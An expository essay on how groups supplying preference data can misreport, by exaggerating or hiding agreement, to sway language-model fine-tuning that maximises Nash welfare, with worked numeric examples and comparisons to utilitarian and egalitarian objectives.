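# Strategic misreporting of preferences when models are trained to maximise Nash welfare

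## What does Nash welfare training maximise, and what do groups report to it?

Developers commonly adjust a language model by showing people pairs of its responses and asking which they prefer. Different groups of people often prefer different responses. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share the cost of a single model, such as the departments of one company or hospitals in one city with different specialities. Whoever trains the model must decide how much each group's preferences count. One option is to maximise Nash welfare, the product of the groups' gains, where a group's gain is how much better off the model leaves it than some baseline. The mathematician John Nash proposed maximising this product in 1950 as the solution to a bargain between two people.

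Nash welfare is the product of the groups' satisfaction, so it is zero if any group's satisfaction is zero. A trainer who maximises it therefore cannot leave one group with nothing to give another a large gain, whereas a trainer who maximises the sum can. But the trainer sees only the data each group supplies, not its actual satisfaction, and a group that understands the training rule can supply false data to pull the model its way. Economists call this strategic misreporting. Whether it benefits the group depends on how the rule uses the data.

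### From comparisons to a policy

The training data is a large set of comparisons. In each, an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these marks to give each response a reward, a number representing how much people like it, and then trains the model to produce responses with a high reward.

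Developers usually convert marks into numerical rewards with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a statistical model of choice. It assumes that someone who assigns rewards r(A) and r(B) to two responses picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). If the rewards are equal, either response is equally likely to be picked, and the choice becomes more predictable as the gap widens. To fit the model, the developer searches for the rewards that make the observed marks most likely.

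Suppose two groups compare two possible responses to a prompt, A and B. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.2. Group 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. If their annotators answer honestly, group 1 picks A in about 69% of comparisons and group 2 in about 27%. The developer can use the 69% to recover the gap of 0.8 between group 1's values for A and B, but not the values themselves, because adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the choice probabilities.

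The simplest approach would be to pool everyone's marks and fit one reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this already settles disagreements between annotators. Given unlimited data and a fully flexible reward function, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. A developer who pools the data has therefore more or less adopted the Borda voting rule without choosing it.

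*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what is lost when preference data from different groups are pooled. Half the population assigns rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 to the responses A, B and C, and the other half assigns 0, 1/2 and 1. In the pooled data every pair splits evenly, so the fitted reward is the same for all three responses, and A or C may be chosen by chance, leaving half the population with nothing. A developer who keeps the group labels and fits one reward per group can see that B is a compromise worth 1/2 to everybody. But all three responses have the same total reward, so a rule that adds up rewards still wouldn't favour B. To select B, the developer needs both the separate rewards and a rule that takes into account how they are distributed.

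Whichever rule is used, training produces a single policy, which is the trained model viewed as assigning a probability to each possible response. A group's value is its expected reward under that policy. If p is the probability of A in the two-response example, group 1's value is 0.2 + 0.8p and group 2's is 1 − p, and the same p applies to both groups. In practice developers also subtract a KL penalty, a term that grows as the new policy moves away from the initial model. The example omits this penalty because doing so simplifies the arithmetic and leaves the conflict between the groups unchanged.

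### Three objectives and one weight

Utilitarian aggregation picks the policy with the largest sum of the groups' values, weighted if the groups differ in size. The egalitarian objective maximises the value of the worst-off group, and the Nash objective maximises the product of all the groups' values. All three are isoelastic welfare functions, which average the groups' values after raising them to a power α. The utilitarian case is α = 1, the Nash case is α = 0, and the egalitarian case is the limit as α goes to minus infinity. The lower α is, the more a low value for one group reduces the overall welfare.

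In the two-response example, with baselines of zero and equal weights, the Nash objective is (0.2 + 0.8p)(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p − 0.8p². Its slope, 0.6 − 1.6p, reaches zero at p = 0.375. Truthful reports therefore give group 1 a value of 0.5 and group 2 a value of 0.625. The other two objectives, worked out on the same numbers, land elsewhere:

| Objective | Probability of A | Group 1's value | Group 2's value |
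|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Nash | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Egalitarian | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.556 |

Maximising the utilitarian sum puts all the probability on B, because moving probability to A lowers group 2's utility slightly more than it raises group 1's. Maximising Nash welfare instead raises group 1's utility from 0.2 to 0.5 and reduces the total from 1.2 to 1.125. Economists often describe Nash welfare as a compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian objectives. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves formal versions of the claim that this compromise is closer to the utilitarian side, though in this example the Nash policy is much closer to the egalitarian one.

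The baseline comes from bargaining theory. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, measured each person's utility from what that person would have without any deal. His illustration is a barter between Bill and Jack, who own various small things, and the best trade by his criterion leaves Bill 12 units better off than before and Jack 5, a product of 60. Later writers call the starting point the disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the four conditions that single out Nash's rule:

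- nobody can gain without someone else losing;
- parties in identical positions get identical results;
- the units in which a party's utility happens to be written make no difference;
- removing options that the parties did not choose does not change what they chose.

Dropping the second condition allows weighted versions, in which each party's gain is raised to an exponent that represents its bargaining power. In model training, the natural choice of exponent is the group's size.

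With weights w_i, values V_i and baselines d_i, the trainer maximises the product of the terms (V_i − d_i)^(w_i). Taking logarithms turns this into a sum of terms w_i log(V_i − d_i), which has its maximum at the same policy. The slope of log x is 1/x, so a small improvement in group i's value raises the objective by the size of the improvement times

w_i / (V_i − d_i).

A utilitarian sum would use plain w_i here, but the Nash objective divides w_i by how much the group has already gained. If two equally large groups have gains of 0.1 and 0.5, their weights are 10 and 2, so the trainer will take 0.04 from the better-off group to give 0.01 to the other. The trainer estimates both V_i and d_i from what each group reported, so a group counts for more when its reports make it appear badly off.

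At the optimum, a small change in p produces equal weighted gains and losses. When p is 0.375, the weights are 2 for group 1 and 1.6 for group 2. Raising p by 0.01 would raise group 1's utility by 0.008 and lower group 2's by 0.01, and each change is 0.016 after weighting. *Balancing Costs and Utilities in Future Networks via Market Equilibrium with Externalities* (2025), a paper on sharing network resources, states the general condition: no move away from the Nash optimum can make the weighted sum of percentage changes in utility positive. Engineers call this proportional fairness.

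If the weights are fixed at 2 and 1.6, the Nash policy also maximises an ordinary weighted sum, as does every other p in this example. The weighted gains, 2 × 0.5 and 1.6 × 0.625, both equal 1, as an egalitarian would want. Matveenko (2011), in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights*, traces this use of weights to link the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian solutions to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1969. Nash welfare training is therefore utilitarian training with weights determined by the data. Some recent algorithms work more or less this way. In *Projection Optimization* (2025), Xiong and Singh optimise non-linear objectives by solving a series of weighted sums. *APPA* (2026), a method for training on the preferences of scattered groups, does not maximise Nash welfare, but it similarly gives more weight to groups whose past rewards were low and lowers the weight again as they catch up.

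### Two other things named after Nash

Nash welfare is a quantity that a single trainer maximises. It is not directly related to Nash's better-known idea, Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices by independent players in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes the method of Zhong and colleagues as "non-game" and reserves its game category for work on parties that report strategically.

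The confusion is worse with the method introduced in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023). The method sets up a game between two policies, where the payoff is the probability that a random person prefers one policy's response to the other's. Training looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. The objective does not include groups or their gains. In the two-response example, with equal-sized groups and annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a random annotator prefers B to A about 52% of the time, so this method (without its penalty term) would always answer B. A policy that maximises Nash welfare would answer A with probability 0.375.

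### A training algorithm for Nash welfare

Zhong and colleagues' paper, first circulated in March 2024 and since revised, contains the most fully worked-out procedure for maximising Nash welfare from comparison data. Each record in the data includes a prompt, two responses, the preferred response, and the group the annotator spoke for. A group can be one person or many annotators who answer for the same constituency.

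The algorithm first estimates a reward function for each group. It represents each prompt-response pair as a long list of numerical features, taken for instance from a pretrained model, and treats a group's reward as a weighted sum of these features plus a fixed constant that keeps all values positive. Estimating so many weights separately for each group would require a lot of data, so the method assumes that all the groups' weight vectors lie in the same low-dimensional subspace. The algorithm learns this subspace from all the groups' comparisons together, which improves the estimates for each group, but each group has its own position within the subspace, so their preferences can still differ.

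Next, the algorithm builds a confidence set around each group's estimate, containing the rewards that are plausible given that group's data. The set shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. The algorithm then scores each candidate policy by the lowest Nash welfare it would have under any combination of plausible rewards, and returns the policy with the highest score. The method is "pessimistic" in that a policy scores poorly if it looks excellent only because nobody compared the relevant responses.

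The gap between the resulting policy's Nash welfare and the best achievable also provably shrinks with the square root of the sample size, provided the data cover the responses that the best policy would use. In a simulation with 24 groups, three prompts and nine responses, the method came closer to the optimum than fitting each group separately at every sample size reported. Two versions that pooled the groups remained substantially short of the optimum however much data they had.

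The guarantee compares only deterministic policies, which give one fixed response to each prompt. On a single prompt with responses A and B, such a policy would have to choose one, and the Nash choice would be B. The restriction matters less over many similar prompts, because a policy that answers A on three prompts in eight gives each group the same average value as p = 0.375.

A more serious limit is the explicit assumption that feedback is not strategic. Pessimism guards against having too few answers, so it does not help when a group gives many answers that consistently follow a false reward function. As that group's data grow, the confidence set shrinks around the false rewards.

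### What a group can misstate

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes, so he did not have to consider misreporting. A trainer does not have this knowledge. In the model of Sun and colleagues, each group privately knows its reward function and its size, and reports both. A group may claim more members than it has, or report a more polarised preference than it holds.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines misreporting for raw comparisons. A labeller has a true reward function but may answer as though it had a different one, with the usual randomness of the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Group 1, whose honest annotators pick A 69% of the time, could tell them to pick it 90% of the time, and the trainer would then infer a reward gap of about 2.2 instead of 0.8. A training rule is strategyproof if no labeller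 can raise its expected reward by misreporting, whatever data the others supply. This reward is always measured with the true reward function, since a group has to live with the resulting model. A weaker version of the definition allows misreporting to raise a labeller's expected reward by at most a small amount ε.

Under the Nash objective, a group can also misstate its baseline. In the textbook case, the baseline is a fact about the world. Kıbrıs's running example is a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country. If it fails, the old tariff stays and the country does not join, and an analyst can try to estimate what that outcome is worth to each side. A trainer might use each group's satisfaction with the initial model as the baseline, and the obvious way to measure that is to ask the group.

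A group can raise its weight, w_i/(V_i − d_i), by claiming a larger size, which raises the numerator, or a higher baseline, which lowers the denominator. The rewards it reports show the trainer which responses it wants and, through V_i, also determine how well off it seems to be. Under a utilitarian sum, a group's reports don't affect its weight unless it lies about its size.

Kleine Buening and colleagues have proved that existing methods, including an earlier version of Zhong and colleagues' method, are not strategyproof. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) had earlier argued that strategyproofness is a less pressing concern when the number of possible responses is very large and the outcome is a scoring function rather than a single winner. The best lie is indeed harder to compute over millions of responses than over five candidates, but a group only needs a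 lie that gives it a better result than the truth. In the two-response example, group 1 gets 0.5 and group 2 gets 0.625 when both report truthfully, so a misreport benefits the group that makes it if that group ends up with more than this.

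## Does exaggerating the strength of a preference pay?

The simplest way for a group to exaggerate is to multiply all its rewards by the same number. This preserves its ranking of responses and the proportions between its rewards, but overstates how much it cares about everything. The exaggeration is effective under a utilitarian sum but changes nothing under the textbook form of Nash welfare, though some versions written for language models lack this protection.

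### A multiplier cancels in a product but not in a sum

Group i gains nothing by multiplying its rewards and its baseline by a positive number k. Its value is an average of its rewards, so its reported gain under every policy changes from V_i − d_i to k(V_i − d_i). This multiplies every policy's Nash product by the same factor, k^(w_i), so the same policy still has the largest product. The group's weight, w_i/(V_i − d_i), also shrinks by a factor of k, which cancels the k-fold increase in its reported improvements. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists this scale invariance among the attractions of Nash welfare.

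In a utilitarian sum, exaggerating by a factor of k raises the group's term from w_i V_i to k w_i V_i, as if the group had k times as many members.

In the two-response example, suppose training maximises a utilitarian sum with a KL penalty of strength 0.1, starting from a model that gives A and B equal probability. The best policy chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−D/0.1)), where D is the total reported reward for A minus the total for B. With truthful reports, D is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so p is about 0.12 and group 1's value is about 0.30. If group 1 doubles its reported rewards to 2 and 0.4, D becomes 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 and p rises to about 0.998. Group 1's true value is then close to 1, while group 2's falls from 0.88 to almost 0. Even a 25% exaggeration would raise p to 0.5.

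The jump is so large because the penalty is weak. Halpern and colleagues warn that a weakly penalised policy turns small errors in the fitted reward into large shifts of probability. It amplifies lies in the same way. With a penalty ten times as strong, doubling would move p only from 0.45 to 0.65.

If group 1 doubles its reported rewards, the Nash objective with baselines of zero changes from (0.2 + 0.8p)(1 − p) to (0.4 + 1.6p)(1 − p), which is twice as high at every p and still peaks at p = 0.375. The egalitarian objective has the opposite weakness to the utilitarian objective, because it favours whichever group reports the lowest rewards. If group 1 halved its reported rewards, the egalitarian choice of p would rise from 0.444 to 0.643.

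Because of scale invariance, the Nash objective ignores true differences in intensity as well as false ones. If the stakes for group 1 really doubled, the policy would not change. Whether that is a defect depends on what one thinks the numbers mean. *The Bargaining Problem* treats each person's units as arbitrary, and *Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011) defends this with an example. Someone who rates a bike at 8 and a book at 2 likes the bike four times as much, and ratings of 40 and 10 would express the same thing. A utilitarian who believes that one group's 8 can be compared with another's will not accept this defence.

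### Exaggerating with comparisons alone

A group that supplies only comparisons can exaggerate by having its annotators answer more consistently than their real preferences warrant. If group 1's annotators pick A 83% of the time instead of 69%, the fitted gap doubles to 1.6, the same gap the trainer would see if the group cared twice as much. Only the gaps matter in the penalised utilitarian example, so this 14-percentage-point increase raises p from 0.12 to 0.998.

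A group can exaggerate without anybody lying. Suppose group 1 puts each comparison to five members, who answer honestly and independently, and then submits the majority verdict. A wins about 82% of these votes, so the trainer infers a gap of 1.54, nearly double the true one. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent alignment projects similarly reduce split answers to a majority label and discard the split as noise. If only one group does this before handing over its data, it has exaggerated the strength of its preferences.

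The trainer could not detect exaggeration from the comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies annotators whose choices depend on the reward gap times an unknown multiplier, which in that paper represents attention. It proves that the choice probabilities do not determine the gap and the multiplier separately, and that more data, a larger reward model or a Bayesian prior will not by itself solve the problem. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates rewards and workers' reliability together, but its model assumes that all workers judge the items by the same rewards, which lets the method compare each worker with the rest. Even then, it has to fix the overall scale by convention. Groups that want different things do not share the rewards that this comparison requires.

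Research on annotator quality tends to treat consistency as a sign of good work, which is reasonable when the concern is carelessness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes models that give each annotator a "rationality" parameter, which is larger when the annotator's choices follow the rewards more closely. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) interprets a similar parameter as commitment to the job. By either standard, an exaggerating group looks diligent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving annotators less weight in reward fitting if they score low on several measures of consistency, including consistency over time. Asked the same question twice, an honest annotator from group 1 would repeat their answer 57% of the time, and one who exaggerates by picking A 83% of the time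 would repeat theirs 72% of the time. In pooled data, the exaggerator would therefore get more weight than the honest annotator, in addition to the inflated gap.

If the annotators always pick A, the fitted gap grows without bound. Developers have their own reasons to prevent that, which somewhat limits how much a group can exaggerate. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats runaway gaps as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models and adds a term to the training objective to restrain them. Zhong and colleagues cap the overall size of each group's reward weights at a number B. This kind of cap leaves the most room for exaggeration to the groups with the mildest preferences, because they start furthest below it.

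The cap can also fail badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case for the earlier version of Zhong and colleagues' method in which one labeller strongly disagrees with all the others and overstates its preference on a feature that nobody actually cares about. With enough data, the resulting policy gives the labellers an average value close to zero, although another policy would have given them close to the highest possible value. This is a worst case, so it is little guide to typical losses, but it shows that losses can be large even when rewards are bounded.

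### The constant that keeps values positive

Zhong and colleagues add a constant, C0, to every reward. They require C0 to be larger than BL, where L is the largest permitted size of a response's feature vector, so that the resulting value is positive whatever weights the fitting produces. Preference data cannot determine which C0 is right, because comparisons provide information only about the gaps between rewards. The researchers acknowledge that different choices of C0 may lead to different optimal policies, and they make their guarantees conditional on the one chosen.

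C0 also breaks the scale invariance. When group 1's annotators answer more consistently, the fitted weights grow but C0 stays fixed. The group's reported value changes from C0 + V to C0 + kV, which is not a constant multiple of the original. This is equivalent to giving the group a baseline of −C0 that does not scale with its rewards.

With C0 = 1, the objective in the two-response example is (1.2 + 0.8p)(2 − p), which peaks at p = 0.25 and gives group 1 a true value of 0.40. If group 1 doubles its rewards, the objective becomes (1.4 + 1.6p)(2 − p). The peak moves to p = 0.5625, and group 1's true value rises to 0.65. For a general multiplier k the optimum is

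p = 0.375 + C0 × (0.5 − 0.625/k),

or the nearest end of the range if this falls outside 0 and 1. When C0 is zero, k drops out. Otherwise p rises with k, and the larger C0 is, the more a given exaggeration achieves:

| C0 | p, truthful | p, rewards doubled | Group 1's true value, truthful | Group 1's true value, rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
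| 2 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9375 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |

Once C0 reaches 4, the outcomes match those of a utilitarian sum, which selects B when both groups are truthful and A when group 1 doubles its rewards. This happens because log(C0 + V) is close to log C0 + V/C0 when C0 is much larger than V. The sum of these terms is a constant plus the sum of the values divided by C0, which the utilitarian policy maximises. Maximising a product depends on the ratios between values, and adding a large constant brings those ratios close to 1. In the 2011 paper's example, adding 1,000 to the ratings of the bike and the book gives 1,008 and 1,002, which reduces a fourfold preference to a ratio of about 1.006.

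Large values of C0 are the realistic ones under Zhong and colleagues' condition. A doubled reward of 2 is possible only if BL is at least 2, so C0 would have to exceed 2. At those values, group 1 gets at most 0.30 by reporting truthfully and at least 0.80 by lying. Zhong and colleagues' objective is therefore much more utilitarian, and easier to manipulate by exaggeration, than its name suggests.

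One fix is to derive the constant from each group's own fitted rewards, for instance by setting the reward of the group's worst response to zero. Any multiplier k then scales the constant too, so p is 0.5 in the example for every k. However, this makes the reported worst response the baseline, so a lie about that response matters more than before.

A small constant is much less harmful, but the objective may include other terms. *TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to answer factual questions equally well for different social groups. For each group, it adds the reward R to a multiple of log(R + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents numerical trouble. The groups are simulated and report nothing, so they cannot misreport. If real groups supplied the rewards, the plain R term would reintroduce the utilitarian incentive to exaggerate, even with ε at zero.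 With the groups' values from the two-response example and equal weight on the two terms, this objective gives p of about 0.34 under truthful reports and 0.49 if group 1 doubles its rewards.

### Geometric mean or sum of logarithms

Writers on Nash welfare use the product, its logarithm and the geometric mean (for n groups, the nth root of the product) interchangeably. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), for example, defines Nash welfare as an average of logarithms and remarks that maximising it is the same as maximising the geometric mean. This is correct when the objective contains nothing else, but the two are no longer equivalent once the trainer subtracts a KL penalty.

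If one group multiplies its gain by k, the sum of logarithms rises by log k, but its slope with respect to the policy stays the same. The geometric mean and its slope both become k^(1/n) times as large. The penalty does not grow, so training moves the policy further from the initial model, as it would under a weaker penalty. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the slope of the product, which is the product itself times the sum of each group's reward divided by its value. Multiplying one group's reward and value by k leaves that sum unchanged but makes the product, and therefore the slope, k times as large.

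Under the penalised geometric mean, exaggeration can hurt the group that does it. In an example with two equal groups, a penalty of strength 0.1 and a uniform initial model, p starts at 0.5. The unpenalised Nash optimum is 0.375, so training lowers p, against group 1's wishes. The penalised geometric mean gives p of about 0.403 with truthful reports, about 0.391 if group 1 quadruples its reported rewards, and about 0.42 if it divides them by four. Group 1 prefers the initial model to the Nash policy, so it gains by understating its preferences. Group 2 prefers the Nash policy and gains by exaggerating. The sum of logarithms gives p of about 0.384 in all these cases.

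The effects here are small compared with those of C0, and they shrink as the number of groups grows, because with n groups a multiplier enters only through its nth root. Training on logarithms easily avoids them. The choice still deserves attention because geometric means are used as training targets. *GTAlign* (2025), for example, uses the square root of user welfare times model welfare, although the user and the model are not groups in the sense used here.

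Scale invariance also covers only exaggeration that multiplies all of a group's rewards by the same factor. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, give an example with two parties who must agree on a number x between 0 and 1. One party's cost is x² and the other's is (x − 1)², and each has a cost of 1 if they don't agree. The Nash solution is x = 0.5. If the first party reports its cost as x⁴, its ranking of outcomes is unchanged, but the solution moves to about 0.60, which is worse for that party. Reporting x instead of x² would have moved the solution to about 0.42, which is better for it. Gupta and colleagues note that such distortions may be deliberate or may arise by accident when a developer fits rewards to comparisons. Deliberate distortion amounts to lying about the relative value of different responses, which multiplying every reward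 by the same factor does not change.

### Normalising the rewards

The standard utilitarian defence against exaggeration is to put every group's rewards on a common scale before adding them up. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the arguments for doing so. Normalisation gives everyone something like one vote, whereas without it, someone who reports the highest number for every item in a division of goods receives all of them. Aziz also answers the objection that normalised totals mean little if people's real utilities are not on that scale. If a policy achieves 90% of the highest possible normalised total, no other policy would still be at least as good for everyone, and better for someone, after its value to each person was cut by a tenth. This holds whatever units each person's utility is measured in.

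Developers who combine several rewards already normalise them, for reasons unrelated to strategy. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that when it combined two training signals of different scales without normalising each one, the larger dominated the updates by about a factor of ten, leaving the other with almost no effect. Its solution follows *GDPO* (2026), which normalises each reward separately before combining them. For each prompt, the trainer samples several responses, then takes each reward in turn, subtracts its average across those responses and divides by its standard deviation. The division cancels any multiplier that a group had applied to its reward.

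How a group can still gain by misreporting after normalisation depends on which feature of the rewards is fixed. Sun and colleagues consider two rules, one that fixes a group's highest reward at 1 and one that fixes the sum of its rewards at 1. They prove that, without payments, a group whose rewards are all positive and not all equal can always do better under either rule by misreporting than by reporting truthfully. The group lowers the reward it reports for its least favourite response and, under the fixed-sum rule, also raises the reward it reports for its favourite.

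Group 1's true rewards of 1 and 0.2 already satisfy the fixed maximum. If it reports 1 and 0 instead, the penalised utilitarian p rises from 0.12 to 0.5, and group 1's true value rises from 0.30 to 0.60. Under the fixed-sum rule, its honest rewards are 0.83 and 0.17, which give a p of about 0.03, and reporting 1 and 0 also raises p to 0.5. Normalisation prevents group 1 from pushing p to 0.998, but the group still gains substantially by lying.

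The trainer could close this loophole by counting every group's worst response as 0 and its best as 1. Sun and colleagues rescale rewards to this range in their experiments because their reward models produce numbers of different sizes. With only two responses, a group then has nothing left to exaggerate. The drawback is that a group that barely prefers A, at 0.51 against 0.50, now counts as much as one for which the choice is vital. The two looser rules can keep the gap between that group's rewards small only because they let its size depend on what the group reports. With three or more responses, a group can still misreport its rewards for those between its worst and best. Sun and colleagues show that a group typically benefits from lying even when its lowest reward is already zero.

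An independent measure of preference intensity would avoid the dilemma. Halpern and colleagues mention response time, which can carry information about how strongly an annotator feels. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that most methods that use intensity infer it from a reward model fitted to plain comparisons, and instead asks annotators how much they would pay for the better response. Honest annotators would give the trainer the information about intensity that comparisons leave out. But a strategic group can inflate a hypothetical price as easily as a reward, and can coach its annotators to answer quickly, so neither measure removes the incentive to exaggerate unless the group has to pay the price it states.

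## Does hiding agreement with other groups pay?

In the two-response example, group 1 prefers A but values B at 0.2. If it reports that B is worth nothing to it, the Nash objective changes from (0.2 + 0.8p)(1 − p) to p(1 − p), and p rises from 0.375 to 0.5. Group 1's true value rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while group 2's falls from 0.625 to 0.5. The true product falls from 0.3125 to 0.30, so a trainer who believes the report gets less Nash welfare than they would with honest data.

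Scale invariance doesn't prevent this lie, because no multiplier turns rewards of 1 and 0.2 into rewards of 1 and 0. The lie makes group 1 look worse off, since its reported gain at the old policy drops from 0.5 to 0.375, which raises its weight from 2 to about 2.67. It also makes A look more valuable to group 1, because the reported benefit of replacing B with A grows from 0.8 to 1. The change in weight doesn't affect a utilitarian sum, but the larger benefit does, and with a weak KL penalty that is enough for the lie to help group 1. With the penalty of 0.1 used earlier, the lie raised group 1's true value under the utilitarian sum from about 0.30 to 0.60, a larger gain than under Nash welfare.

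How much group 1 gains under Nash welfare depends on how much it likes B:

| Group 1's true value for B | p, truthful | Group 1's value, truthful | Group 1's value after reporting B at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If group 1 reports honestly, it ends up with 0.5 when B is worth less than half as much to it as A. Its tolerance of B benefits only group 2, because reporting that tolerance leads the trainer to produce B more often. If group 1 hides its tolerance, it keeps the benefit for itself.

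### Hiding a compromise

Counting each group's worst response as 0 and its best as 1 prevents this lie when there are only two responses, but only by treating an honest group 1 as if it had hidden its agreement. With three responses, the lie is still possible under this normalisation. Suppose group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0, group 2 has the opposite preferences, and both value a compromise C at 0.6. If both groups report truthfully and the baselines are zero, Nash welfare training always produces C, which gives a product of 0.36. An even mixture of A and B would give only 0.25.

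Now suppose group 1 reports C at 0.41. The trainer produces A about 15% of the time and C otherwise, which raises group 1's true value to about 0.66 and lowers group 2's to about 0.51. Group 1's ranking, best reward and worst reward stay the same. Its annotators only have to pick A over C in 64% of comparisons instead of 60%, and C over B in 60% instead of 65%.

The lie can backfire. If group 1 reports C at less than 0.4, C looks like a poor compromise, so the trainer mixes A and B evenly and group 1 gets 0.5. To lie well, group 1 has to know roughly how much group 2 likes C.

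In this example, group 1 has no reason to understate its value for the compromise, C, if the trainer maximises a utilitarian sum. Without a KL penalty, the trainer chooses C whether group 1 reports its true value of 0.6 or a false value of 0.41. With a penalty of 0.1 and an initial model that produces the three responses equally often, the false report lowers group 1's value from about 0.58 to 0.54, because C loses probability equally to A and B. Group 1 would do better to overstate its value for C. Under Nash welfare, however, a group that claims to get little from the compromise receives more of its favourite response as compensation.

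### Why risk aversion weakens a bargainer

Bargaining theorists have studied this kind of lie in terms of risk aversion. A party's utility function is concave if each further step towards its favourite outcome adds less utility than the step before. Economists call such a party risk-averse because it prefers a certain, middling outcome to a gamble between extremes with the same average. Group 1 is risk-averse in this sense about C, which is worth 0.6 to it, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss between A and B.

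Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a party does better under Nash's rule when its opponent is more risk-averse. In the tariff negotiation in Kıbrıs's survey, for example, the European Union values a tariff t between 0 and 1 at 1 − t, the candidate country values it at t, and both get zero without a deal. The Nash solution is t = 1/2. If the candidate is more risk-averse, with utility √t, it still wants the highest possible tariff, but the solution drops to 1/3.

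Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, explain the result by comparing percentage changes in utility, which balance at the Nash solution. At t = 1/2, raising the tariff by 0.01 would raise a utility of t by 2% but a utility of √t by only about 1%, and it would lower the European Union's utility by 2%. The more risk-averse candidate therefore has a weaker claim to the increase.

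A candidate whose true utility is √t can recover the loss by reporting t instead. Kannai (1977) and Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that reporting the least concave utility that fits a party's ranking of outcomes is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other party reports. When two parties divide a single good, the least concave utility is a straight line, so both report it and split the good equally, even if one is actually much more risk-averse.

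*Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) sets out two restrictions that this result relies on. The first is that everyone already knows how each party ranks the outcomes, so a party can lie only about the curvature of its utility. This is reasonable with a single good, since everyone wants more of it. The second is that each party must report a concave utility, which ensures that a least concave report exists. When Gómez drops the concavity requirement, the dominant strategy disappears and there are many possible equilibria.

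Group 1's lie about C falls outside the concave case. A report between 0.5 and 0.6 would leave the policy unchanged, so to change it, group 1 has to claim that it would rather toss a coin between A and B than have C. Its best report is just above 0.4 because group 2 reports C at 0.6. If group 2 reported 0.7, group 1 could go down to just above 0.3.

The trainer collects comparisons because it doesn't know the groups' rankings either. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, notes that parties have no dominant strategy when rankings are private. The risk-aversion results therefore suggest in which direction a group should misreport its preferences, but not by how much.

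They can even suggest the wrong direction when the outcome is a lottery, as it is with a trained policy. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that might leave a party worse off than no agreement. A more risk-averse party then needs better terms to compensate for the risk, so its risk aversion can help it. This could happen in training if the baseline is a group's satisfaction with the initial model and the new model sometimes gives responses that the group likes less. The group would gain by claiming to be more attached to the initial model than it is, which amounts to claiming a higher baseline.

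Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, find another exception under a theory of risky choice in which people distort probabilities instead of valuing each extra dollar less. Two risk-averse parties then reach the same division however risk-averse they are. This exception matters less for language models because standard training takes a plain average of rewards over the policy's responses.

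Rausser and Simon show that the original result can also fail in ordinary bargaining. A party can be more risk-averse about all outcomes except the very worst and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent. Under Nash's rule, a party's bargaining strength depends on how it values outcomes between a breakdown in negotiations and the deal it would otherwise get. So when a group supplies preference data, the rewards it reports for poor and middling responses are especially important. Group 1's lies about B and C both concern such responses.

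### Free-riding on likes and dislikes

A trainer might try to limit lying by asking each group only which responses it likes. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, analyse public decisions based on this kind of report, such as how a club should divide its meetings between time slots. A rule chooses a mixture of outcomes, and each party's utility is the total share of the mixture given to outcomes it likes. If the outcomes are responses, the mixture is a policy, and a group's utility is the probability that the model gives a response the group likes.

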